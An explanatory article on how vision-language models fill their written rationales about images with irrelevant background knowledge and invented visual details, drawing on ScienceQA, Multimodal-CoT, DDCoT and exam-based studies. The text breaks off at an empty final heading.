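# Irrelevant background knowledge and invented detail in model-written explanations of images

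## What a rationale is, and when a question about a picture requires looking

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about medical scans. Many of them write out reasoning along with the answer. This reasoning is called the rationale, whether it comes before or after the answer. Asking a model to write its reasoning steps first is called chain-of-thought prompting. It is usually compared with direct answering, in which the model gives only the answer.

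A rationale about a picture can draw on the picture and on stored knowledge, meaning whatever the model retained from training and can state without an image. Most good explanations need both. But a sentence based on the picture can read the same as one recited from memory.

### From an image to words

The language part of a model works on vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). An image therefore has to be converted into vectors of the same kind. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to do this in LLaVA, an early open model. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors $Z$, one for each small patch. A matrix $W$, learned in training, then converts them into visual tokens $H = W \cdot Z$, which are vectors of the same length as those the language model uses for words.

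A later version, LLaVA-1.5, turns a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into only 576 visual tokens, in a 24 by 24 grid, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). Google's Gemma 3 starts with a larger picture, 896 pixels on each side, and cuts it into 4,096 patches, but then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Each of those tokens represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so in a photograph of a fossil, one token may cover both a thin rib and much of the plain rock around it.

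In many models, the visual tokens then join the text sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarizes one such family, Qwen2.5-VL, in which the patch vectors sit in the model's context like any other token and the model attends to both image and text as it writes. (Attention lets each position in the sequence draw information from other positions.) In MOSS-VL, however, visual tokens never enter the text sequence, and 12 of the 48 layers access them separately (*MOSS-VL Technical Report*, 2026). *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) also describes "native" models, which learn from images and language in one shared system instead of attaching an encoder to a finished language model. These differences matter little here because in all of these models the next word depends on the image and the text so far.

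In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same content as an image and as a caption, and compared the internal representations. After training on visual instructions, the image and caption representations became strongly informative about each other in the middle layers, where the language model already represented concepts learned from text. They did not study rationales, but the result suggests why a picture of a snake fossil might make everything the model has retained about snakes easy to retrieve.

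Now the writing. Let $v$ be the image, $q$ the question and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_N)$ the text that the model produces, rationale and answer together. Its probability is a product over words (strictly, over tokens):

$$p(y \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid v, q, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for all the words before the $i$-th. The model computes a probability for every possible next word, picks one, and adds it to the input for the next step. Liu and colleagues train LLaVA with this formula, and *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a model of quite different design.

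Suppose the model writes a rationale $r$ and then an answer $a$. The product splits in two:

$$p(r, a \mid v, q) = p(r \mid v, q) \cdot p(a \mid v, q, r)$$

If $r$ contains a false sentence about the picture, the second factor is conditioned on that sentence. It is also conditioned on the image, so the model can in principle correct itself. But the product does not mark the false sentence as doubtful, and a claim the model made up enters the computation much as a sentence typed by the user would. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give an example about two magnets in which a model without access to the picture wrote that two south poles faced each other. Its reasoning from that false claim was correct, but its answer was wrong.

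Researchers had already found the same problem in text-only models. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. Asked separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Those models are old, but the result is hard to explain by ignorance alone, and the earlier text had influenced what came after it. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to images, using simulated conversations in which a question about an image follows a false description.

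When the model writes the answer before the rationale, the product becomes $p(a \mid v, q) \cdot p(r \mid v, q, a)$, and the rationale cannot affect the answer. The answer can still affect the rationale, so a wrong answer can lead to an explanation that fits it.

### ScienceQA

Much of the early work on rationales for pictures uses one dataset, ScienceQA. In *Learn to Explain*, Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022) assembled it from IXL Learning's school material. IXL Learning is an online learning platform. The dataset has 21,208 multiple-choice questions for grades 1 to 12, in natural science, social science and language. Nearly half (10,332) come with an image, more often a diagram than a natural picture.

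The questions were attractive because most come with written reasoning. About 84% have a lecture, which gives general knowledge for a whole class of problems, and about 90% have an explanation, which gives the specific reason for the answer. Lu and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 give its answer first and then the lecture and explanation, while Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA to write the reasoning before the answer.

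The average lecture is 125 words long, and the average explanation is 48. The 17,798 questions with a lecture share only 261 different lectures, or about 68 questions per lecture. A model that learns to imitate these rationales will therefore write mostly text that would fit dozens of other questions equally well. Some of the general padding in model-written rationales may simply come from imitating such examples.

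ScienceQA is outdated as a measure of skill. LLaVA, trained on the dataset, scored 90.9% in 2023, above the human participants' overall score of 88.4%. The dataset is still useful because its questions come with worked reasoning, so a reader can ask why each sentence is included.

### One fossil, four sentences

One ScienceQA question, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reprint, shows a picture of a fossil and asks which trait the animal had. The accompanying text identifies the animal as *Palaeopython* (an extinct genus of snake from Europe), mentions that it lived in trees, and gives its maximum size. The options are black stripes on its skin, large fins on its body, and the correct answer, a long, thin body.

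The four sentences below are invented examples, not model output. They are based on the assumption that the picture shows a snake's skeleton lying more or less whole in the rock.

1. "A long, curving row of small bones runs across the rock." (a grounded observation)
2. "A snake's backbone runs the length of its body, so a long, narrow row of vertebrae means a long, thin body." (a true and useful general fact)
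3. "Pythons kill their prey by squeezing it." (a true but irrelevant fact)
4. "The snake is resting on a branch, and dark stripes run along its shiny skin." (an invented detail)

A statement is grounded if a reader can check it against the image and the image supports it. The sentence about the row of bones is grounded. The sentence about backbones does not describe the picture, but a reader could not get from the bones to an answer without it or something like it. Using stored knowledge in a rationale is therefore not a fault in itself.

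The sentence about squeezing prey is irrelevant background knowledge, meaning a general statement, often true, that does not help answer the question. The sentence about the branch is an invented visual detail, meaning a statement about what the image shows that the image does not support. Invented visual details are one kind of what researchers call hallucination. Relevance depends on the question, so the squeezing sentence would become the most useful one in the explanation if the question were how the animal caught its food. The branch would still be an invented detail whatever the question, because the photograph shows only rock.

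They also do different damage. The remark about prey takes the reader some time and may obscure the one observation that matters. The stripes can change the answer, because the option about black stripes looks like a good match once "dark stripes run along its shiny skin" is in the text. Stripes appear among the options and trees appear in the accompanying text, so a model could construct the whole scene from the question and general knowledge of snakes, without using the image.

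Borderline cases depend on small differences in wording. For example, "*Palaeopython* had scales" is background knowledge about an animal, but "The fossil shows scales" is a claim about this picture. If only bones are visible, that claim is an invention, even though the animal surely had scales.

Another problem with the stripes is that skin usually decays before a fossil forms. The lecture attached to the question similarly states that only a few body parts usually survive. A photograph of bones in rock shows the colours of mineral and stone. A rare exception is a fossil snake from Spain, roughly ten million years old, whose skin still held pigment cells. McNamara, Orr and colleagues (2016) worked out its colour pattern in *Reconstructing Carotenoid-Based and Structural Coloration in Fossil Skin*. Science News called the case unusual and reported that calcium phosphate in the rock had preserved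 the layers of the skin. The researchers identified green, yellow, brown, black and cream by comparing the shapes of the cells with those of living snakes. Even so, the colours were not visible in the fossil. The announcement from the lead author's university, University College Cork's *New Paper in Current Biology* (2016), describes the remains as "colourless". A model that reports stripes from an ordinary photograph of a fossil skeleton has no evidence for them, even if the living animal was striped.

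### Right answers without looking

A right answer to the fossil question does not prove that the model looked at the picture, and this weakness matters for everything built on questions like it. Because the name *Palaeopython* contains the word "python", a schoolchild or a language model would choose the long, thin body without seeing the picture. Elimination also works, since large fins make little sense on an animal that lived in trees.

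A model that answers in this way relies on the language prior, the tendency to write what is usual for a subject, whatever the image shows. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training does so little to discourage it. Compare the best possible model that uses the image, which gives each answer its probability $p(a \mid q, v)$, with the best possible model that ignores the image and gives $p(a \mid q)$. The difference between their average training losses is

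$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the wording nearly gives the answer away, this quantity is small, and so is the penalty for ignoring the picture.

Suppose a question has three options, the text alone justifies 90% confidence in one and 5% in each of the others, and the image would settle the answer. Using the image then lowers the expected loss by about 0.39 (in natural-logarithm units). If the text gave no hint, the reduction would be about 1.10, nearly three times as much. This argument concerns what training permits, and experiments are needed to determine how far a given model ignores its images.

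The simplest way to test whether a question requires looking at its picture is to take the picture away. Lu and colleagues did this with Top-Down, an older visual question-answering model, on ScienceQA questions that have an image. Random guessing scores about 40% on these questions. Top-Down scored 52.8% with only the question, the options and the accompanying text, and 54.9% with the picture added. This small gain may be due to Top-Down as much as to the questions, because a weak model might miss evidence that a better one would use.

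Far stronger models also do well without pictures. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. They also described the missing pictures in detail, and *Mirage* reports no noticeable difference between those descriptions and ones written with a picture present. The paper calls this a mirage and distinguishes it from ordinary hallucination, in which the model adds false details to a picture it was given.

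But a model that can answer without a picture may still use the picture when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without the image, and treats the result only as a proxy, because the text of a single answer cannot show whether the model used the image at all.

### Observation and outside knowledge

An observation question is one whose answer must be read from the particular image, even if general knowledge helps to interpret it. An example is "Is the cup to the left of the plate?", and the GQA dataset consists largely of questions about such visible facts. Other questions need outside knowledge. The A-OKVQA dataset has about 25,000 of these, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe as calling for a broad base of commonsense and world knowledge. To say which country a flag in a photograph belongs to, for example, a model has to see the flag and also know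 which country uses it.

Many questions need both looking and background knowledge, and the boundary is not sharp. Ahmed and colleagues tested models on questions that were all nominally about images, covering ten kinds of material, from chest radiographs to scanned documents and video frames. Having the image raised accuracy by anywhere from about 1 percentage point in one domain to 77 in another.

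A question requires looking if the correct answer could change when the picture is swapped for another of the same general kind. By that test, the fossil question as ScienceQA words it is hardly an observation question, because the text names *Palaeopython* and the answer stays the same whatever photograph accompanies it. If the question left out the name and the remark about trees, and asked only which trait the animal in the picture had, a fossil fish would call for a different answer from a fossil snake. The model would then have to look at the picture, though it would still need to know what a backbone is.

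## Published examples of rationales that leave the picture

ScienceQA's *Palaeopython* question does ask the pupil to look, ending with an instruction to select "the trait you can observe on the fossil". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on ScienceQA and supplied it with features computed from each image, so it had access to the photograph. In the reply they print in an appendix, the model chose the large fins.

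Its rationale starts with what a trait is and how scientists use fossils. It then gives three examples, which are a fossil of an animal with a spiral-shaped shell, a fossil of a plant with small leaves, and the footprint of an animal that could walk on land. It ends with the fact that most body parts do not survive when a fossil forms. None of this describes the photograph. There is no mention of a snake, bones or fins, so nothing in the rationale supports the answer that follows.

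The model had reproduced a ScienceQA lecture almost word for word. The figure's reference rationale is the same lecture followed by the right answer, and it does not describe the snake fossil either. This explains why the caption places the case among answers that are "incorrect while the CoT is correct" (CoT stands for chain of thought). That label is fair if a correct rationale only has to be free of false statements. But the rationale does not explain why the model picked fins, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues remark that a correct rationale may have no necessary connection with the answer options.

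The shell, the leaves and the footprint are irrelevant background knowledge, but the sentence "This fossil tells you that the animal had a spiral-shaped shell" is harder to classify. In the original school lesson, "this fossil" presumably referred to a separate picture, which was lost when the lesson was converted to plain text. Next to a photograph of a snake fossil, the sentence reads as a claim about the snake, which would make it an invented visual detail. Anyone checking the rationale sentence by sentence would first have to decide what "this" refers to.

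### True sentences that do not help

Recited lectures seem to go along with wrong answers more generally. *SCITUNE* (2023) describes models trained to write both the lecture and the question's own solution, and measures how many words each part shares with its reference. The lecture matched its reference better than the solution did when a model answered wrongly, and worse when it answered correctly. One would expect this if a model can memorise the shared lectures but has to work out each solution afresh.

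The reference texts also contain irrelevant facts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues print another output in which the model is asked which animal is a bird, a red-tailed hawk or a tiger shark. Its rationale mentions that tiger sharks are active mostly at night, which has no bearing on the question. The reference text includes this fact too, so the digression did not originate with the model. The figure presents the rationale as correct.

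Lu and colleagues give examples of similar failures by GPT-3. GPT-3 accepts only text, so a small captioning model described each picture in a phrase, and GPT-3 received that phrase instead of the picture.

One question is which ocean is highlighted in a picture. The caption described the picture as a painting of a penguin on a blue background. GPT-3 wrongly answered the Pacific, with the explanation that it is the largest ocean and covers more than a third of the Earth. The first claim is true and the second is roughly true, but an ocean's size is no evidence that it is highlighted. The explanation is irrelevant background knowledge, and would be even if the Pacific had been the right answer.

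In another case, the question asked which persuasive appeal an advertisement mainly used, and the caption mentioned a black dog in front of a fence. GPT-3 correctly chose emotion, explaining that the advertisement tries to make people feel a certain way about the product and does not rely on logic or character. Lu and colleagues label this explanation irrelevant and blame the caption's lack of visual detail. The label is a little harsh, since the explanation is on topic, but the explanation amounts to a definition of emotional appeal applied to an ad. It would fit any emotional advertisement because it does not identify anything in this one that appeals to emotion.

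Lu and colleagues also had three crowd workers rate each explanation and took the majority judgment. The workers rated 88.5% of GPT-3's explanations as relevant, and 65.2% as relevant, correct and complete. These figures are weak evidence about explanations of images, because many of the questions have no image and an explanation counted as relevant if it was related to the question, even if it didn't help to answer it.

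### Details that were never in the picture

GPT-3's answer about rainfall in Christchurch is a clear case of invention. The picture was a climate graph, and the question asked whether April, December or May is the wettest month on average. The caption mentioned only photographs of colourful objects, but GPT-3 wrote that the graph showed average monthly rainfall from 1971 to 2000, and gave figures of 154.8 mm for December, 153.1 mm for May and 151.4 mm for April. It answered December, which was wrong.

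Every number in that explanation is an invented visual detail. The numbers also look made up, because they fall by exactly 1.7 mm each time and the three months that GPT-3 ranked as the wettest of the year are the three answer options. A reader without the graph would probably still find this explanation more convincing than the one about the Pacific, because it has decimals and a date range.

GPT-3's invention is unsurprising because it never received the graph, but a model that does receive the picture can make a similar mistake. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a membrane divides a closed container in half. A diagram shows the particles on each side before and after they spread out evenly, and the question asks in which direction more of them moved. According to the reference, there were 3 particles on the left and 5 on the right at first, then 4 on each side, so more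 moved left. The model wrote that there were 5 on the left and 4 on the right, then 5 on each side, and concluded that more moved right.

The model's general account of how particles spread is correct, but its particle counts are invented visual details. The counts also contradict each other, since a closed container cannot hold nine particles and then ten. The sentences around the numbers are almost the same in the reference and the output. A model that has learned this sentence pattern has to supply numbers to complete it, whether or not it can count the particles.

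Both of those models are several years old. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a newer example, a picture of the solar system with Saturn missing. Nearly all the models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, recited the standard list of planets, Saturn included. They were describing the picture rather than explaining an answer, but the error is the same as in the earlier example of *Palaeopython* and its scales.

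Stored knowledge is the obvious explanation here. But in another case from the same work, all the models followed the picture. It showed a bird stirring soup, and they described the bird as cooking, even though the prompt included a remark that birds typically cannot cook. This may be because a cooking bird is conspicuous, while a missing planet is easy to overlook, and a model that has begun a familiar list can easily continue to the end.

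### Background knowledge in place of a diagram

The most systematic set of cases comes from a school exam. In *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test*, Ga and Chang (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in versions available in May 2025, the Earth Science I exam that South Korean students sat in November 2024. The exam has 20 multiple-choice questions with five options each, and it relies heavily on graphs, maps and diagrams. They prompted each model to copy out the question, answer it and explain how to solve it.

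Ga and Chang tried three formats: whole exam pages, one cropped question at a time, and typed text with the pictures as separate files. The third removed most of the difficulty of reading the page. In that format, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 68% of the marks, while GPT-4o earned 22% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20%, both about what guessing would earn. Ga and Chang sorted all 36 of the three models' wrong answers by cause.

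After a first reading by hand, the researchers asked Gemini to draft the error categories, revised them over several rounds of discussion with Gemini, and had a colleague check the result. Gemini was also one of the models under study, so it helped define the errors used to assess it. When an answer contained two errors, each counted as half an error.

| Type of error | What the model did | Count | Share |
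|---|---|---|---|
| Visual data misreading | Took a wrong value, axis or trend from a graph or table | 9 | 25.0% |
| Flawed reasoning | Made a logical leap or started from a baseless premise | 7 | 19.4% |
| Schematic misinterpretation | Missed the meaning of a diagram's symbols or rules | 6.5 | 18.1% |
| Concept misapplication | Applied the wrong scientific principle | 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Process hallucination | Skipped a step, such as checking the figure, and substituted related knowledge | 4 | 11.1% |
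| Factual hallucination | Relied on irrelevant or false outside knowledge | 2 | 5.6% |
| Spatio-temporal failure | Failed to reconstruct a change in time or space | 2 | 5.6% |
| Calculation–concept gap | Calculated correctly but missed what the result meant | 1 | 2.8% |

Process hallucination, as Ga and Chang call it, comes closest to the problem of knowledge replacing observation. Their main example is the third question, about how rock melts, which came with a graph of pressure and temperature that included a melting curve. Hot rock can melt as it rises, because lower pressure reduces its melting temperature. Geologists call this decompression melting. But the rock at a marked point on the graph would melt only if its path crossed the curve, and a solver has to check that on the graph. Both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash applied the general idea without checking and chose the same wrong option.

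This case is hard to classify as irrelevant background knowledge, because decompression melting is real and is exactly what the question is about. The error is the step from "rising rock can melt" to "this rock melts", which is a claim about the graph. If the graph does not support that claim, it is an invented visual detail. Ga and Chang describe the answers without reprinting them, so it is unclear whether either model stated the claim explicitly.

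The other process hallucinations are a mixed group. In a question about stars, Gemini 2.5 Flash misjudged the brightness of one star because it relied on the general rule that white dwarfs are very faint instead of calculating from the data. This is much like the melting case. One of GPT-4o's answers is in the category because it guessed instead of calculating, with no mention of background knowledge. Another is included because it placed a location at 30° north when, according to Ga and Chang, the question gave no information about latitude. Yet their notes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer to the same question describe latitude as the graph's horizontal axis, so GPT-4o may just have misread the graph. The category therefore covers five answers, two of them counted as half, and general knowledge clearly took the place of the figure in only three.

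The fusulinid case is a factual hallucination. The question concerned a mass extinction at the end of the Ordovician period, and GPT-4o supported its answer by stating that fusulinids died out then. Fusulinids were single-celled sea creatures that disappeared at the end of the Permian, nearly 200 million years later. Ga and Chang call the claim both inaccurate and irrelevant to the question. Looking more closely at the figure would not correct the error, because that requires outside knowledge of the history of life.

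On the melting question, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread the text in the whole-page format and took the subject to be rock salt. It explained, plausibly, that rock salt can melt as the temperature rises, and it still picked the right option. When given the typed text and a clean copy of the graph, it got the question wrong.

### What chosen examples can establish

One real output proves that an error occurs, and examples also show what the error looks like, which a score cannot do. Without the published Christchurch figures, few people would think to check whether a model's measurements are evenly spaced, or whether its list of the wettest months just repeats the answer options.

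Published examples are a poor guide to how often rationales leave the picture, because authors choose them for a purpose. *From Stages to States* (2026), for instance, prints a ScienceQA question about the ages of fossils on which its own method succeeds and three others fail. The example may be genuine, but because it was selected, it can't be used to estimate how often any of the methods fails. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues drew the outputs for their case study at random, which is better, although they still chose which ones to print.

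Ga and Chang avoid this problem by classifying every wrong answer in one format. However, their 11.1% is a share of wrong answers only, which excludes 24 of the three models' 60 answers. Some of the correct answers could have equally unfounded explanations, as the rock salt case suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three, had no errors of either hallucination type, so the figure may already be too high for better models on similar questions. It is a rough indication at best, because it comes from one exam and very few cases.

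Examples are even weaker evidence that stored knowledge caused an error. The *Palaeopython* answer suggests that the model used neither the photograph nor what people commonly know about snakes, although it had recited a lecture. A model that drew on basic facts about pythons would have rejected the fins, so too much knowledge probably doesn't explain the error.

The question itself can also mislead a model. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests built on questions with false premises, pairs a picture of a folded newspaper with a question about the position of a magazine that isn't there. The model first wrote that the object was "a newspaper or a large magazine", then treated it as the magazine and answered. In another case, it noted that no licence plate was visible, but looked for a substitute and gave a position anyway. In both cases, the model seems to have accepted that the object must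 be there because the question mentioned it, which would explain the answers without any general knowledge about newspapers or cars.

Even the answer to the melting question has more than one possible explanation. Ga and Chang describe GPT-4o as trying to evade difficult reasoning, but a written answer can't establish that. The model may have ignored the graph. It may also have tried to read the curve, failed, and used background knowledge instead, or it may have misread the curve and added the general principle afterwards. All three could produce the same text. Redrawing the curve so that the correct answer changes, then asking again, would be a better test.

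## Early experiments that changed what the rationale was built from

Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups varied the information a model received when it wrote a rationale. Some models received only the text of the question. Others also received a caption, features computed from the image, answers from a separate visual model, or facts from an outside source. Because the questions stayed the same, differences in accuracy are better evidence about causes than printed examples are.

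The models are long out of date. Most were either small language models that the researchers trained on ScienceQA or large ones, such as ChatGPT, that could not accept an image at the time. Models that never received the picture are still useful here because their rationales certainly did not draw on it. This is much harder to establish for a current vision-language model, which has the picture available for every word it writes.

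### Reasoning without the picture

Zhang and colleagues, who trained the model behind the *Palaeopython* answer, called their system Multimodal-CoT. They began with a language model of about 200 million parameters and gave it only the text of each question, the options and any accompanying passage. When they trained it to give just the answer, it scored 81.63% on ScienceQA's test questions. It scored 69.32% when trained to write a rationale before the answer, and 69.68% when trained to write the rationale afterward.

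Bad reasoning surely led the model to some wrong answers, but most of the 12-point fall in accuracy probably has another cause, because accuracy fell almost as far when the rationale came after the answer and so could not affect it. One possible cause is the training. A ScienceQA rationale usually runs to more than a hundred words and an answer to a handful, so a small model that learns to write both in a single output gets most of its practice on the rationale.

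Lu and colleagues had met a similar problem and suspected that models reached their output limit before giving an answer. Zhang and colleagues ruled this out for their own model, whose outputs always stayed below 400 tokens, within the limit of 512. Training a small model to write explanations does not always hurt its performance. UnifiedQA, a language model of about the same size, had improved from 70.12% to 74.11% when Lu and colleagues trained it to add an explanation after its answer.

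Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the rationale. They trained one model to write rationales and a separate model of the same design to read a rationale and choose an answer. With text alone, this two-stage system scored 78.57%, about 3 points below direct answering. Even this gap may overstate the harm, because the answering model learned from ScienceQA's own rationales, which often end by stating the correct answer. Training therefore rewarded it for following the rationale and gave it no practice with false ones.

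Zhang and colleagues then supplied the picture as a caption added to the text and as features from an image encoder, which the system combined with its representation of the words.

| What the system received | Answer only | Rationale first, in two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 81.63% | 78.57% |
| Text and a caption | not reported | 79.37% |
| Text and image features | 82.62% | 85.31% |

Image features raised the score for direct answering by only 1 point, but they raised the two-stage system's score by almost 7. Writing a rationale lowered the score by 3 points without image features and raised it by nearly 3 with them. That reversal is the most informative result in the paper, more so than the widely visible drop to 69.32%.

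Captions hardly helped. A captioning model describes a picture in general terms, without information about which detail a later question will depend on. For example, a caption that mentions two magnets doesn't help if the answer depends on which poles face each other.

A larger language model did not make up for the missing image either. The text-only two-stage system with 738 million parameters reached 83.97%, below the small system with image features. The large system with image features reached 90.45%.

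All of these scores are averages over the whole test set, and about half of ScienceQA's questions have no image, so the effect on questions with an image is presumably larger than the average effect. According to an appendix, the researchers also added captions to the text, which may have raised the 85.31% score slightly.

### Two magnets and one wrong pole

Zhang and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen errors from the text-only two-stage system. In 28 of them (56%), the rationale contained invented information that led to the wrong answer. The system with image features corrected 17 of these 28 (60.7%).

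Some of the 17 might have been corrected anyway. Many ScienceQA questions have only two options, so a retrained model will correctly answer some of the questions it previously missed by luck. As a rough comparison, image features reduced total errors on the test set by about 31%. The improvement among cases with invented rationales seems to have been larger, although the total also includes new errors that the retrained system made.

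One of the corrected cases is the earlier magnet example, where the task is to decide whether two magnets in a picture will attract or repel each other. In the reference rationale, the north pole of one magnet faces the south pole of the other, and opposite poles attract, so the magnets will attract. The text-only system wrote that the two south poles were closest to each other and that like poles repel, so the magnets would repel. With image features, the system reproduced the reference rationale exactly.

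The false version contains no irrelevant background knowledge, since the rule about poles is needed to answer the question. As with the particle counts, the model had learned a sentence pattern with gaps to fill, and it named two poles it had no way to see.

Zhang and colleagues scored rationales with RougeL, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. Suppose the two texts have $m$ and $n$ words, and the longest sequence of words they share, allowing gaps, has length $L$. If missing words and extra words count equally, the score is

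$$\text{RougeL} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The reference rationale about the magnets has 46 words, and the false version has 47. They share 42 words in order, so the false version scores 84/93, or about 90 out of 100. The text-only system averaged 90.73 over the whole test set. A rationale can therefore get the decisive fact and the conclusion wrong and still score about as well as that system's average output. The system with image features averaged 93.46, less than 3 points more.

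A follow-up shows the same weakness in RougeL. *Boosting the Power of Small Multimodal Reasoning Models to Match Larger Models* (Tan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) kept the two-stage design but changed the training so that the model produced several versions of each rationale and combined them by a kind of vote. Compared with an earlier version of Multimodal-CoT, RougeL rose only from 96.97 to 97.98, while accuracy rose from 84.91% to 90.64%. Accuracy was 84.70% without the vote on rationales, so the gain seems to have come through the rationales. One explanation is that the few words that changed were often ones that mattered for the answer.

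Human judgements differ even more sharply from the overlap score. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *DDCoT*, had people rate rationales from Multimodal-CoT, GPT-3 and their own method on a scale from 0 to 5. Multimodal-CoT's rationales had a RougeL of 0.970 out of 1, against 0.249 for GPT-3's and 0.287 for DDCoT's. Yet Multimodal-CoT was rated lowest for correctness, at 68% of the maximum, compared with 76% for GPT-3 and 86% for DDCoT. The order was the same for relevance.

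These ratings come from the developers of one of the three methods, and nobody rated the reference rationales. Some of the low ratings may be due to ScienceQA's lectures, which Multimodal-CoT copied well and which often have little to do with the picture. Either way, a rationale's similarity to the reference is poor evidence that it describes the image correctly.

### Separating the reasoning from the looking

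DDCoT itself, short for Duty-Distinct Chain-of-Thought, was an attempt to get useful rationales from a large language model that could not see. Zheng and colleagues had noticed two different failures. When they gave GPT-3 or ChatGPT only the question and the instruction to think step by step, the rationale had nothing to do with the picture. When they added a caption, the model started to invent things. For one diagram, the caption was simply "a food web", and the model wrote that the primary consumers were the zooplankton and the kelp. It had no information about which organisms the diagram contained. (Kelp is not a consumer in any food web, since it makes its own food from sunlight.)

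The method divides the work between two models:

1. ChatGPT splits the question into simple sub-questions and answers the ones it can. Zheng and colleagues instruct it to assume that it knows nothing about the picture, and to write "Uncertain" wherever it cannot determine the answer.
2. BLIP-2, a vision-language model, looks at the picture and answers the uncertain sub-questions.
3. ChatGPT combines all the answers into a rationale. The instructions at this stage warn that some of the supplied information may be invalid and ask for a selection of the valid parts.

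For the magnets, ChatGPT would ideally supply the rule about poles and mark which poles are closest as uncertain. BLIP-2 would then only have to name those two poles, which requires no knowledge of how magnets behave, and ChatGPT would not need to guess what the picture shows.

Zheng and colleagues gave the finished rationales and image features to a small answering model they trained on ScienceQA. They compared this with giving the same model either no rationale or rationales that GPT-3 had written from the question alone.

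| Rationale supplied to the answering model | Text questions | Image questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.25% | 75.16% | 80.45% |
| Written without the image | 89.61% | 75.06% | 82.96% |
| DDCoT | 91.23% | 83.34% | 87.34% |

Rationales that GPT-3 wrote without the image added more than 4 points on text questions, so its stored knowledge was useful to the answering model, but they gave no net gain on image questions. Someone who looked only at the average for all questions would have concluded that these rationales helped. DDCoT's rationales raised the score on image questions by about 8 points.

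The two groups of questions overlap. "Text questions" have an accompanying passage, and "image questions" have a picture. According to Lu and colleagues, 6,532 ScienceQA questions have both, which is more than 60% of each group.

This overlap makes the flat score on image questions more worrying. If scores on questions with both a passage and a picture had not changed, scores on passage-only questions would have had to rise by about 12 points to account for the gain in the text score. It seems more likely that scores rose on the shared questions and fell on the picture-only ones. If all questions without a picture gained equally, the reported averages imply a gain of about 4 points on the shared questions and a loss of about 7 on the picture-only ones. These estimates are rough because Zheng and colleagues do not report the groups separately, and the calculation also assumes that the test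 set has the same mix of questions as the full dataset.

### True but irrelevant, relevant but invented

Zheng and colleagues also had people rate the authenticity of the rationales, meaning how free they were of hallucination. These ratings are more interesting when compared with the accuracy that the same kind of rationale produced on image questions.

| How the model produced the rationale | Authenticity (0 to 1) | Accuracy on image questions |
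|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 0.883 | 75.06% |
| From the question and a caption | 0.602 | not reported |
| With reasoning and looking divided | 0.783 | 78.19% |
| Divided, with uncertainty marked | 0.855 | 83.34% |

The rationales written from the question alone were the most truthful, but they did not help with image questions. A model given only the question can fill a rationale with general statements about school science, which are mostly correct. These rationales are the clearest example of irrelevant background knowledge. They contain few false claims about the picture because they rarely mention it.

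Adding a caption lowered authenticity from 0.883 to 0.602, even though it gave the model more information. Once the model had the words "a food web", it could write about the particular food web in the question, but it had to make up the organisms. This made the rationales much less accurate, though more relevant. Most of the invented visual details in the published examples are similarly relevant to the question, including GPT-3's rainfall figures.

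To tell whether a rationale is grounded, a test has to check both whether its statements are true and whether it addresses the question. Counting false statements alone would rank the image-free rationales above DDCoT's, and the invented food web could score well on relevance alone. Zheng and colleagues give no sample size for the authenticity ratings, so the ratings are weak evidence for exact differences, but the gap between 0.883 and 0.602 is large.

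Marking uncertainty seems to have mattered more than splitting the question. When Zheng and colleagues had the language model break a question into parts without dividing the duties, image accuracy was 75.61%. The language model could not see the picture, so it still had to guess at the visual parts. Dividing the duties brought accuracy to 78.19%, and stressing uncertainty brought it to 83.34%. Leaving out the last step, in which ChatGPT combines the answers, reduced it to 77.49%.

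In the last step, ChatGPT has to pick out BLIP-2's valid answers without seeing the picture, so it can only judge whether they are plausible. On ordinary school diagrams, this will correct some real mistakes. But if a picture shows something unusual, ChatGPT could reject a correct observation because it conflicts with what it learned in training, a risk that these scores cannot measure.

The answering model also needed access to the picture, even when it had a good rationale. Zheng and colleagues tested rationales and image components separately and together. A text-only answering model scored 72.93% on image questions. Adding DDCoT's rationales raised this to 75.81%, and adding the image components without a rationale raised it to 75.16%. Adding both raised the score to 83.34%, a gain of 10.41 points, which is about twice the sum of the separate gains.

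Part of the explanation may be that the rationale helped the model find the right part of the image. One component uses the rationale to filter the image features before they reach the language model. Replacing the filtered features with the original ones reduced accuracy on image questions to 80.32%. A relevant sentence may therefore help both by supplying a fact and by directing the model to useful visual information. A sentence about magnets in general would probably do less to direct the model to that information.

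### When outside knowledge helped

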